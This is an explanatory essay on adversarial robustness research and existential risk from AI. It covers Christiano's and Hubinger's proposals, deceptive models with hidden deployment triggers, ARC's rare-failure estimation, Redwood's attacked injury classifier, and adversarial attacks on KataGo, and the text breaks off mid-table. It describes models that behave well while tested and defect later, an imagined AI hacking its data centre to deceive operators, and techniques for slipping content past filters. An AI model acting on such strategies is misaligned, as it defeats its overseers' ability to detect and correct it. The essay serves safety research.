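# Is adversarial robustness research relevant to existential risk from AI?

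## Christiano's case for training against the worst case

Adversarial robustness research studies how well an AI model keeps behaving as intended on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen or built to make it fail. A well-known kind is a photograph with added noise that is too faint for a person to notice but makes an image classifier name the wrong object. For a chatbot, it may be a prompt that bypasses the model's safety training. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which researchers repeatedly find inputs on which the model fails and train it on them. This reduces the failures but does not eliminate them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a research agenda from the nonprofit FAR AI, observes that every contemporary machine learning system is vulnerable to adversarial attack, and warns that robustness may keep lagging behind average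 performance as systems improve.

People disagree about whether adversarial robustness research bears on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Those who worry about that risk mostly worry about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A classifier that mislabels a photograph has no goal of its own, so its errors seem at first to be a separate problem.

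Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, connected adversarial robustness to existential risk in a February 2018 essay, which the Alignment Forum republished a year later. Training normally adjusts a model to lower its average error over many examples, so a mistake that occurs once in ten million examples barely changes the average. Such a mistake is tolerable if somebody can notice it and repair the damage. Christiano's premise is that powerful systems may do irreversible damage quickly, even through a single failure. Worst-case performance then becomes the important measure, meaning how badly the model can behave on any input it may meet, including inputs unlike those in training.

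In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with splitting alignment into two problems: giving a system a good training signal when its actions are hard to judge, and avoiding catastrophes. Christiano's case for adversarial training concerns the second problem, and it later led him to propose Redwood Research's attempt to train a highly reliable classifier.

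### Malign and benign failures

Christiano distinguishes *benign* from *malign* failures and does not ask for a model that never errs. In a benign failure, a system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs poorly. It may behave erratically or serve an outside attacker. He compares this to a computer security hole, which creates an opening for conflict but does not systematically work against human values. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but works towards an unintended goal.

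Christiano cares mainly about malign failures, for two reasons. First, they are an existential risk even without any other dangerous technology or situation, whereas benign failures, like human incompetence, become one only where the stakes are already high. Second, he thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, but malign failures seem to him less likely to begin with and perhaps avoidable altogether.

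This limits how far the argument supports robustness research. Misread photographs count as benign failures, and so do most jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training), because the model is serving an attacker. Christiano's argument supports such work mainly as practice in searching for inputs that cause failure, and that method still has to carry over from models that make mistakes to models that competently pursue the wrong goal.

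Christiano also admits that the distinction blurs. Suppose a system predicts what a person would prefer, then searches all available strategies for the one with the highest predicted preference. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search will tend to settle on strategies that exploit the error, so an ordinary inaccuracy leads to competent work towards the wrong end. The same can happen with reward models, which predict human approval so that developers can train other models on the prediction. Christiano hoped to sharpen the distinction by aiming for *corrigible* systems, roughly ones that let people correct them, rather than systems that pursue what they judge to be the best outcome. He called that hope "highly speculative".

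### Three techniques and a smarter overseer

Christiano's approach needs an overseer who can recognise a malign failure. He assumes this overseer is significantly smarter than the model in training, and hopes to get one by *amplification*. In the simplest version, a person judges the model's behaviour with help from the model itself. Such an overseer could plausibly diagnose a failure by looking at an input and an output. This gives training a fairly concrete goal, which is a model that never gives an output the overseer would call catastrophic. Christiano suspected that earlier pessimism about reliability came partly from picturing a model much smarter than the people checking it.

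Adversarial training is the most direct of his three techniques. An adversary, which may itself be a model, searches for inputs that cause catastrophe, and the model then trains on them. But the search has to stop at some point. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, as Christiano supposes, the 25th takes a little over a year and the 35th about a thousand years. The world outside is many times more complex than the training procedure and can turn up failures that the search never reached. Most of his suggestions therefore make the adversary's job easier. Tools for reading the model's internals could point the adversary towards likely failures. Training could also count it as a success when the adversary gets the model to think in a way that would lead to catastrophe under other circumstances, or let the adversary control part of the model's internal computation directly. That control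 needs limits, because an adversary free to rewrite the computation can make any model fail.

Verification aims to prove that no bad input exists. Proofs about large networks are very hard, and for most of what people care about, nobody can write down the property to prove. Christiano gets around the missing specification by treating verification as adversarial search over a wider set of "attacks", including some that correspond to no real input. If nothing in the wider set succeeds, then no real input does either. A well-chosen wider set can be much easier to search than the set of real inputs.

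Transparency means looking inside the model, and Christiano has an argument for why it could help find malign failures in particular. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, makes a part of the network intelligent only by exercising it on training data. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it must rely on parts of the network that already run during training, where conditions happen to keep them harmless. An inspector could therefore look for those parts on ordinary data without guessing the dangerous input. Christiano also warns that repeatedly training away the visible failures may leave exactly the ones inspectors can't understand. He would rather treat a single discovered failure as a near miss and rework the project.

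In a January 2019 revision, Christiano stated the target as *acceptable* behaviour. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) quotes the two conditions for acceptability. First, developers can be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour at all times must not make a hard problem much harder. "Always act optimally" meets the first condition but fails the second because it is far too demanding. "Never print an obscenity" is easy to meet but doesn't protect anyone from a takeover. The standard has to fall between these two, so honest mistakes count as acceptable, and so does doing nothing of interest.

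### A trigger that no tester can produce

Christiano's own counterexample to plain adversarial training is a model that behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes published as a factoring challenge. The model can easily check the factors by multiplying them, but nobody can find them. An adversary could therefore understand the model's rule perfectly and still be unable to construct an input that triggers the bad behaviour. The model would pass every test, then behave badly once somebody published the factors.

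Hubinger explains why a model might have such a rule with *deceptive alignment*, in which a model has a goal of its own and behaves well in training so that it can pursue the goal later. Such a model benefits from any sign that distinguishes deployment from training, and the best signs are easy to check and hard to fake. Cryptography supplies the cleanest example, but text that plainly dates from 2030 would also work for a model trained in the 2020s.

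RSA-2048 has not been factored so far. Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher factored an 896-bit number in September 2026 using the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors, and explains why classical computers still cannot factor the 2048-bit number. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that doing so would be roughly 35 billion times harder than the September record.

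Another of Hubinger's triggers now exists. He imagined a model that misbehaves when it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In one respect this was worse than the RSA case, because RSA-2048 was known to have factors, so an adversary could at least show that a triggering input existed. In 2019 nobody could show that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed, so the model would have passed a test that required showing that a triggering input existed.

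On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he found it working with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. A model with Hubinger's trigger could have passed all its tests in October 2026 and met the trigger in ordinary use in November. The proof is probably too long for a single prompt, but an agent with internet access could download it and run a checker. No known model contains such a rule, but the episode illustrates how little warning developers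 might get between the last clean test and the first bad input.

Letting the adversary edit the model could expose some hidden triggers, but it has two problems. A small edit should be enough to set off an explicit rule such as "if RSA-2048 is factored, misbehave". But a model could carry the same rule in scrambled form, spread over many parts, and deciding whether two circuits compute the same function is in general computationally hard. A competent, well-behaved model may also contain machinery for predicting how a hostile opponent would act, and a small edit could make those predictions look like a hidden plan.

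### Describing the trigger instead

In relaxed adversarial training, Christiano's proposed remedy, the adversary only has to describe a situation in which the model would behave unacceptably, rather than produce an actual input. Christiano calls this description a *pseudo-input* and gives the example "an input that contains a factorisation of RSA-2048". He sets two requirements for the scheme. It should be easy for the adversary to produce a description under which the model would behave unacceptably whenever one exists, and it should be easy enough for a good model to behave acceptably under every description allowed. The second requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which already assume that the model fails, so even a good model could not pass.

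Hubinger turned the idea into a formula. In the simplest version, the amplified overseer names a pseudo-input on which the model M is likely to act unacceptably, then judges whether M really would, and training penalises M if the answer is yes. But a yes-or-no penalty treats an absurd situation like a probable one. Hubinger therefore weights by likelihood. For a pseudo-input α and an input x of the kind M will meet in deployment,

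penalty = P(α is true of x) × P(M acts unacceptably on x, given that α is true of x).

In the RSA case, the overseer estimates how likely the factors are to appear in an input and how likely M is to misbehave if they do, without having to factor anything. The penalty is the product of these two probabilities. If they are 1 in 10,000 and 9 in 10, the penalty is 0.00009. The product never exceeds the true probability of unacceptable behaviour, and equals it when α covers every case in which M misbehaves. Far-fetched descriptions now add little to the penalty because the overseer gives them a low probability, so there is less need to ban them in advance.

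Hubinger acknowledges that this moves the difficulty from the adversary to the overseer, who must estimate the probabilities. To assign a 9 in 10 probability to misbehaviour, the overseer has to see that the rule is there, which means knowing more about M than M does. There must also be a capable model whose good behaviour the overseer can confirm with high confidence, and trainers must be able to find it. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition, and he sees little chance of the proposal working without methods for making models that transparent. A reader of the post worried that a model trained to satisfy the overseer may learn to look acceptable, which makes bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. He replied that the overseer's signal only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, so trainers should use it to keep deception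 from arising.

### What a clean record is worth

Even a model with no hidden trigger may simply misbehave at random, very rarely. Hubinger calculates how much comfort to take from a training run without a single unacceptable act. Let p be the probability that the model behaves acceptably at any one step, the same at every step and independent between steps. Before training, treat all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n acceptable steps, Bayes' rule gives p the probability density (n + 1)pⁿ. The chance that the next m steps all go well is the average of pᵐ under that density:

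∫₀¹ pᵐ (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(m + n + 1).

The chance of at least one failure is the remainder, m/(m + n + 1).

| Clean training steps (n) | Deployment steps (m) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 50% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1 in a million |

A clean record in training is therefore reassuring only if deployment is much shorter than the training run, and popular models are deployed for longer than they are trained. Hubinger notes that the starting assumption is pessimistic, because developers may have good reason to think failures are rare before they test. The risk is also much lower if a disaster requires more than one failure. If it requires two, a 1% risk falls to roughly 0.01%.

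All of this assumes that training and deployment look alike. If a deceptive model can tell them apart, n training steps without misbehaviour are almost no evidence about the next m steps in deployment. Suppose it cannot tell them apart and misbehaves at random, behaving well at each step with probability p. To have the best chance of surviving n training steps and then misbehaving at least once in m deployment steps, it should choose p to maximise pⁿ(1 − pᵐ). Its chance of misbehaving in deployment is then m/(m + n), almost exactly the figure for random failure. So if developers could make deployment indistinguishable from training, a deceptive model would be no worse than an honest one that fails at random, at least if all its opportunities to misbehave are equally valuable to it.

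Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that any of Christiano's techniques could deliver a guarantee. He accepted that an adversary with enough extra information might well find every way in which a system fails, but developers would also need a strong argument that none remained, and he saw no reason to expect one. He thought that transparency tools add safety but are not guaranteed to reveal every failure in a form people understand, and that verification needs a specification that takes a lot of resources to consult.

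Christiano replied that verification may add little overhead if the property is easy to satisfy and the task itself takes up most of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that overhead was not clearly an obstacle. On transparency, Christiano said he was assuming only that whatever is intelligent in a model must have done some work during training, not that models would behave stupidly outside their training data. Neither reply shows how anyone would know that the search was complete, so Shah's objection on that point stands.

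### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has since tried to avoid having to search for inputs that cause catastrophic behavior. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is about estimating the probability that a model acts catastrophically on an input drawn from a given distribution, even when that probability is so low that nobody has found such an input. ARC expects its methods to be instances of the relaxation that relaxed adversarial training requires.

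ARC proposes a new use for a red team, a group that attacks a model in order to test it. ARC treats the team as a process that generates inputs, and asks how likely it is ever to produce one that makes the model act catastrophically. A deceptive model may be extremely good at recognising tests, but it will presumably make a mistake perhaps once in a trillion times. A benign model does not act catastrophically by accident, because catastrophic acts are complicated. The deceptive model's probability of catastrophe should therefore be tiny but far above the benign model's, and a rough estimate could be enough to distinguish them.

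Such an estimate has to come from the model's structure. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only when 20 separate features of the network are active together, and each is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. But this estimate can be wrong if the features are not independent. ARC gives the example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again, and checks that the answers match. The answers always match, but a method that approximates one layer at a time, without accounting for the fact that both layers run the same calculation, treats them as independent coin flips and gives a one-half probability of a match.

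The RSA problem partly remains here. If a deceptive model predicts that a particular input will arrive and the red team cannot produce that input, an estimate over the red team's distribution may miss the danger. ARC gives the example of a cryptographic puzzle that the model predicts somebody will solve. ARC hopes to build estimates that use all the information the model itself has about the inputs it will receive, but it has not yet done so.

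Experiments have used events far less serious than catastrophe. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies ways to estimate how often a small language model, given random text, ranks one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. Plain sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because it returns zero for both. One alternative, importance sampling, draws inputs that make the event more common and then corrects for the bias. Another splits each of n recorded activations inside the network into two parts and recombines the parts into n² artificial activations.

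Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both importance sampling and recombination. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero, while recombination tended to overestimate because the parts are not independent. Their own method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones, just as nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a chance of one in a billion. It beat recombination on one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on two-layer models when the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the score penalised underestimates heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate, which may be the better error in an audit of catastrophic risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language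 Model Output Distributions* (2026) also relies on importance sampling, but estimates the probability of a harmful answer when the query is fixed and the model samples its reply at random.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself moved to simpler networks. In 2025, according to its *ARC progress update*, it took up the more specific goal of predicting a network's output better than random sampling does. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a 2026 algorithm for this that works on multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights. The algorithm computes its estimate from the weights without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Its advantage was larger for rare events. With about as much computation as N samples would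 take, it sometimes came within 30% of the true value for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N, where sampling is essentially useless.

If the method worked on real models, developers could train directly against the estimate, and a model could learn to avoid a disaster that had never occurred in training. But *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind the result, gives good guarantees only for networks at the start of training. These networks have random weights and have not learned anything, including how to deceive. Training builds structure into the weights that the algorithm does not track, and ARC expects that extending the method to trained networks will be much harder.

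## Redwood Research's attempt to build a reliable injury classifier

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that began work in 2021, made Christiano's proposal its first project. The aim was *high-stakes reliability*, which *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) defines as having no catastrophic failures during deployment. Redwood used injuries in fan fiction as a stand-in for the catastrophes that future AI systems might cause. Its system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which no one was injured.

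In the AXRP interview, Daniel Ziegler, who led the team, tied this to existential risk using the same premise as Christiano, that a powerful system could do irreversible damage very quickly. He added that even if developers could perfectly judge a system's actions in training, judging every action in deployment might take too many resources. They would then need a model that gets things right every time, or very nearly, without being checked.

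The ban on injuries was arbitrary, but the task shared some features with this problem. Nobody can formally define an injury in a story, so people have to judge each case. They can check tens of thousands of outputs during training but not hundreds of millions afterwards. Redwood also let attackers write any text, whereas most academic work on image classifiers allows only small changes to a picture. Redwood deliberately made the task easy in other ways. Contractors with no special expertise could recognise failures, and a small model could do well enough for Redwood to aim for a level of reliability that machine learning researchers rarely study.

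### A filter with a very low threshold

A language model trained on fan fiction generated sentences, and a smaller classifier estimated the probability that each one described an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, giving up after 100 attempts.

Redwood trained the first version of the classifier, the baseline, on 166,210 labelled snippets, each made up of three sentences and a continuation. Contractors labelled a continuation as injurious if its most natural reading introduced a new injury to a person or animal, or showed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Injuries counted if they were at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness, death and implied injuries counted too.

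Redwood's system rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. This removed about a quarter of the harmless sentences but hardly reduced the quality of the stories. Raters preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. However, a story can continue in many acceptable ways. When the AXRP host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that winning a game of Go requires much narrower choices, Ziegler agreed that this much caution would probably reduce performance more on such a task.

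### Three rounds of attack

Redwood then paid people to break the classifier. In the first round, contractors wrote snippets on a web page that showed them the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it was injurious and the score was below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.

In the second round, GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased the contractors' snippets. Redwood kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier accepted. People then labeled them again, because rewording can remove the injury. Only about a fifth were injurious.

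In the third round, contractors started from injurious snippets and edited them until the score fell. A tool highlighted the words that affected the score most. When contractors clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. In one fight scene, the suggestions included "katana", "scythe" and "hammer". This round added 4,904 snippets.

Redwood relied on people because it had no automatic way to tell whether an altered snippet was still injurious. Ziegler said that if another model could do this, Redwood should have used that model as the classifier. Contractors were also free to write sentences the generator would almost never produce. Ziegler and colleagues thought powerful misaligned systems might one day deliberately try to get past their filters, so they wanted to expose every weakness in the classifier, including those the current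 generator would never trigger.

### What adversarial training changed

The most impressive figure came from the baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training. Filtering with it cut the share of the generator's sentences that described an injury from about 2.4% to about 0.003%, or one in 33,000.

This estimate needed a correction because a simple count of misses on random snippets doesn't account for repeated draws. If the generator answers a prompt mostly with injuries, the system will draw many continuations before it accepts one, and each draw is another chance for the classifier to miss an injury. Ziegler and colleagues therefore weighted each prompt by 1/p, where p is the share of 100 sampled continuations that the classifier accepted. A prompt where the classifier accepts one continuation in 20 counts 20 times as much as a prompt where it accepts them all.

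Redwood then trained three more classifiers, each time adding the examples from one more attack and removing an equal number of ordinary snippets. It tested all four classifiers on 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 of which were injurious.

| Classifier's training data | Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 | Estimated failure rate after filtering (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories (baseline) | 2 | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) |
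| Plus hand-written attacks | 3 | 0.0049% (0 to 0.0100%) |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 0.0034% (0 to 0.0080%) |
| Plus tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) |

Adversarial training made no measurable difference here, and the counts are too small to rank the classifiers. A classifier that misses two snippets on average would miss three or more in about a third of such tests by chance. The labels of the missed snippets are also doubtful. Four different snippets got past at least one classifier, and the researchers considered only one of them clearly injurious. In another, a character tells a friend that he "didn't look so good" when they last met, which could refer to an injury, an illness or drunkenness. A different opinion about one such snippet could change the ranking. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals, because the test may have missed a few rare failures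 with large weights.

Adversarial training did help against deliberate attacks. Ziegler and colleagues found that the average time a contractor needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. (The tool therefore made contractors less than twice as fast, compared with ten times as fast in an earlier, informal trial with one contractor.) The final classifier caught most of the attacks that had worked on earlier versions. The attacks that beat it worked nearly as well on those earlier versions, so most of its remaining weaknesses were already present in them.

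The failures also seemed milder. A researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier each had beaten. The worst attack on the baseline involved the loss of a hand, while the worst on the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. Still, a contractor could beat the final classifier in less than half an hour, whereas Redwood had hoped for a system in which nobody could find a failure.

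Ziegler matched each kind of test to a strategy that Hubinger considers for a deceptive model. The time needed to find a failure roughly measures protection against a model that waits for a sign that it has been deployed, and the failure rate on ordinary text measures the risk from a model that misbehaves rarely and at random. Redwood made some progress on the first measure, at least against the kinds of attack used in training, but no measurable progress on the second. Filan suggested another strategy, in which the model steers the world into a situation that nobody has tested. Ziegler replied that the steering would already be unacceptable behaviour, and that the overseers were responsible for detecting it.

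### Redwood's reassessment

Redwood's first announcement made the project sound more successful than it was. In September 2022, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the announcement's tone had been too positive and that the project had produced much less progress on alignment than Redwood had hoped.

The most striking new evidence was a failure that Nate Thomas, a co-author of the paper, found in about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool. In the snippet, a couple are talking peacefully about a walk in the garden, and the next sentence begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". Although the injury is unambiguous, the classifier gave the snippet a 0.10% probability of being injurious, so the filter would have let it through.

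Redwood's instructions to its contractors partly explain the failure. Redwood told them to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they mostly wrote hints and ambiguous cases, and the classifier had little training on blatant injuries in disguise. It also failed to learn the examples it was given. With the threshold raised to 50%, it passed more than 99% of a separate set of tool-assisted rewrites, although contractors had labelled 79% of the rewrites in the training set as injurious. dmz attributed this to the models being too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

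Even the doubling of attack time may overstate the improvement. dmz suspected that the classifier had partly learned to flag anything written in the style of the attacks, without becoming more reliable elsewhere. Contractors tended to repeat a few simple tricks, and Redwood updated the model only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. With frequent retraining, the tricks would have stopped working, and contractors would have had to find failures that looked like ordinary text. The same problem could affect much more capable systems. If the attacks are too weak to fool a model, it may learn to defend only against those attacks.

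Redwood therefore did not consider the project a success, but it did not treat the result as clear evidence against adversarial training either, because its own training choices could explain the poor outcome. dmz concluded only that nobody should expect robustness on a difficult task while making lots of mistakes. That conclusion is reasonable, but the project was designed to test Christiano's hope for adversarial training and gave it little support.

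### Failures of understanding and failures of intent

The more important problem for existential risk was the kind of failure Redwood had been measuring. The classifier usually failed because it did not recognize that a sentence involved an injury. dmz classed this as a capability failure rather than a failure of *intent alignment*, since a model that was trying its best could make the same mistake. Christiano draws a similar distinction between benign and malign failures. A much bigger model would have understood more sentences and scored better, but researchers would have learned little from that improvement about how to stop a model from doing harm that it understands.

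In the comments on dmz's post, Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, described giving the exploding-eyes snippet to GPT-3. GPT-3 answered incorrectly when asked directly whether the text contained violence or injury, but it found the injury when Pope prompted it to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, because he had built the snippet to fool Redwood's classifier. He said the important question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking the new model with the same tools. Pope answered that GPT-3 had also failed without the step-by-step prompt, so its success was due to the reasoning.

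Thomas was right about robustness, since nobody had attacked the step-by-step version. Pope's result is still consistent with a capability failure, because the same model answered correctly once it worked through the text this way, with no change in its goals.

To fix this, Redwood proposed studying "competent catastrophes", which a model can cause only because it is capable. dmz gives the example of an AI system that hacks into its own data centre and feeds the operators false data so that everything looks fine. No system does this through confusion, so a capable system with the right incentives should find it easy to avoid such a catastrophe, since it only has to refrain. Redwood counted this among its main reasons for optimism about alignment.

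Two changes would have brought the story task closer to this. Redwood could have counted only injuries that the new sentence described vividly, and it could have trained the generator to avoid them, without a separate classifier. A weak model would then almost never fail, because it could describe an injury vividly only by accident. A model that did fail would have to have learned something about how people describe injuries, and could presumably use it to leave them out. Ziegler told AXRP that a narrower definition alone would not be enough, because the failures should also require coherent, deliberate action. He also wanted training to penalise a wider range of behaviour than the catastrophe itself, as a safety margin.

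The repair would make failures more informative, but a lack of failures would still not be reliable evidence that the model could be trusted. The optimism depends on training that gives the model the right incentives, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. A deceptive model of the kind Hubinger describes would also know how to leave injuries out, and would do so as long as it expected to be tested.

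Redwood did not rebuild the story task. dmz explained that the changes would have meant starting almost from scratch, and that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks where a computer could check for failures. Redwood planned to use these tasks to study whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones and whether simple forms of relaxed adversarial training work.

### Later verdicts

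Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the reassessment appeared, later reviewed it favourably. He thought the classifier had been a reasonable project, and he praised Redwood for admitting that it had overstated its results. In his view, Redwood had not made a similar error since.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the paper, was harsher about the project in January 2026. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, he said it had gone "surprisingly badly" and had little impact. He thought Redwood should have published sooner and started with a project of about a month, so that its beginners' mistakes would have mattered less. He attributed the overselling to pressure to look strong and competent while Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff. Greenblatt recalled that Redwood had also worked on the theory of relaxed adversarial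 training, which "didn't go anywhere".

The basic design has since become common, as AI companies now use classifiers to block dangerous answers from chatbots. Shlegeris saw a strong resemblance to Redwood's project and asked Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, whether the paper had helped with Anthropic's version. Perez said it had not had much influence.

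## Attacks on superhuman Go programs and attempts to defend them

Redwood's classifier was a small model that often got the meaning of a text wrong, so its failures don't show whether a far more capable system would also fail under attack. Attacks on Go programs can test this, because the best programs normally play much better than any person. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its *liberties*.

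Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it always faced an opponent trained to win, and training should already have removed any easily found weakness. An idealised form of self-play provably reaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

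KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then explores how the game might continue, which can correct the network's mistakes. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of moves the program evaluates before it chooses one. With no search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked becomes superhuman at about 128 visits per move, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023). *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold at 64 visits in its follow-up experiments.

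### Training an attacker

The attacking program learned in much the same way as KataGo, except that its opponent was a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The attacker trained only on its own moves, so that it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. To do this, it had to be able to run the network on any position, but it did not need to see the network's weights. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

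An attacking program that started with random weights would lose every game to KataGo at full strength and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their attacker first against an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, they replaced the opponent with a later version or allowed it more search.

### The passing attack

The first successful attacker was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It secured one corner, left a few stones scattered across the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated, and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. The attacker won under the computer rules used for scoring, which remove a stone only if it is certain to be captured and give neither player an empty region that touches both colours. Two human players would have agreed that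 the scattered stones were dead and that KataGo had won easily.

Many Go players thought this was a quirk of the rules. In the LessWrong discussion of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the 2022 version of the paper, critics pointed out that KataGo would have won under any rules that people use. One counted the result as a success for alignment, since KataGo had played the way its human users would want. Tony Wang replied that his team had used the same rules as KataGo's own training, and that KataGo could recognise the danger of passing with enough search. One critic then checked the definitions and withdrew the claim that the rulesets differed.

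The network's mistake was real but minor. On its page about the *Pass attack*, FAR AI acknowledges that the attack stops working once KataGo searches even a little. The team also wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. With this patch, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the passing attacker.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and it found a much more serious weakness. The attacker builds a small group of stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties. An amateur in KataGo's position would capture the small group, but KataGo plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the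 whole ring.

This attacker used about 14% of KataGo's training compute and searched only 600 visits per move. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough because they come from only 50 games each. Searching more helps KataGo, but ten million visits can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so it is not a practical defence.

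The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the attacker is a poor Go player in general and loses to amateurs. This matters because wins by a program that was simply stronger than KataGo would not be evidence about KataGo's robustness.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, offered an explanation in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. Wu suggested that it counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for lines and branching shapes, but in a ring the totals can keep circulating and count the same liberties several times, which makes the ring look much safer than it is. Consistent with this, KataGo often judged a position correctly once Wu broke the ring, even if the inner group was still surrounded.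 Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so self-play put little training pressure on the network to learn a better method. He was more than 70% confident in the broad explanation.

### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but surprising for such a weak player. Wang, a weak amateur, could beat the attacker himself, yet he calculated that somebody who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be among the 250 best players in the world. The attacker was at a disadvantage in these games because it still predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network.

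The attacking program transferred poorly to other Go programs, but people had more success using its strategy against them, which shows that the weakness is not peculiar to KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the paper, learned the attack by studying the program's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other players used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

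### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions based on the cyclic attack. The original attacker eventually won none of 50 games against a version using just 32 visits, but after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the second defence, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which they trained it against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, to find out whether convolutional networks were to blame. New attackers beat all three:

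| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked positions | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
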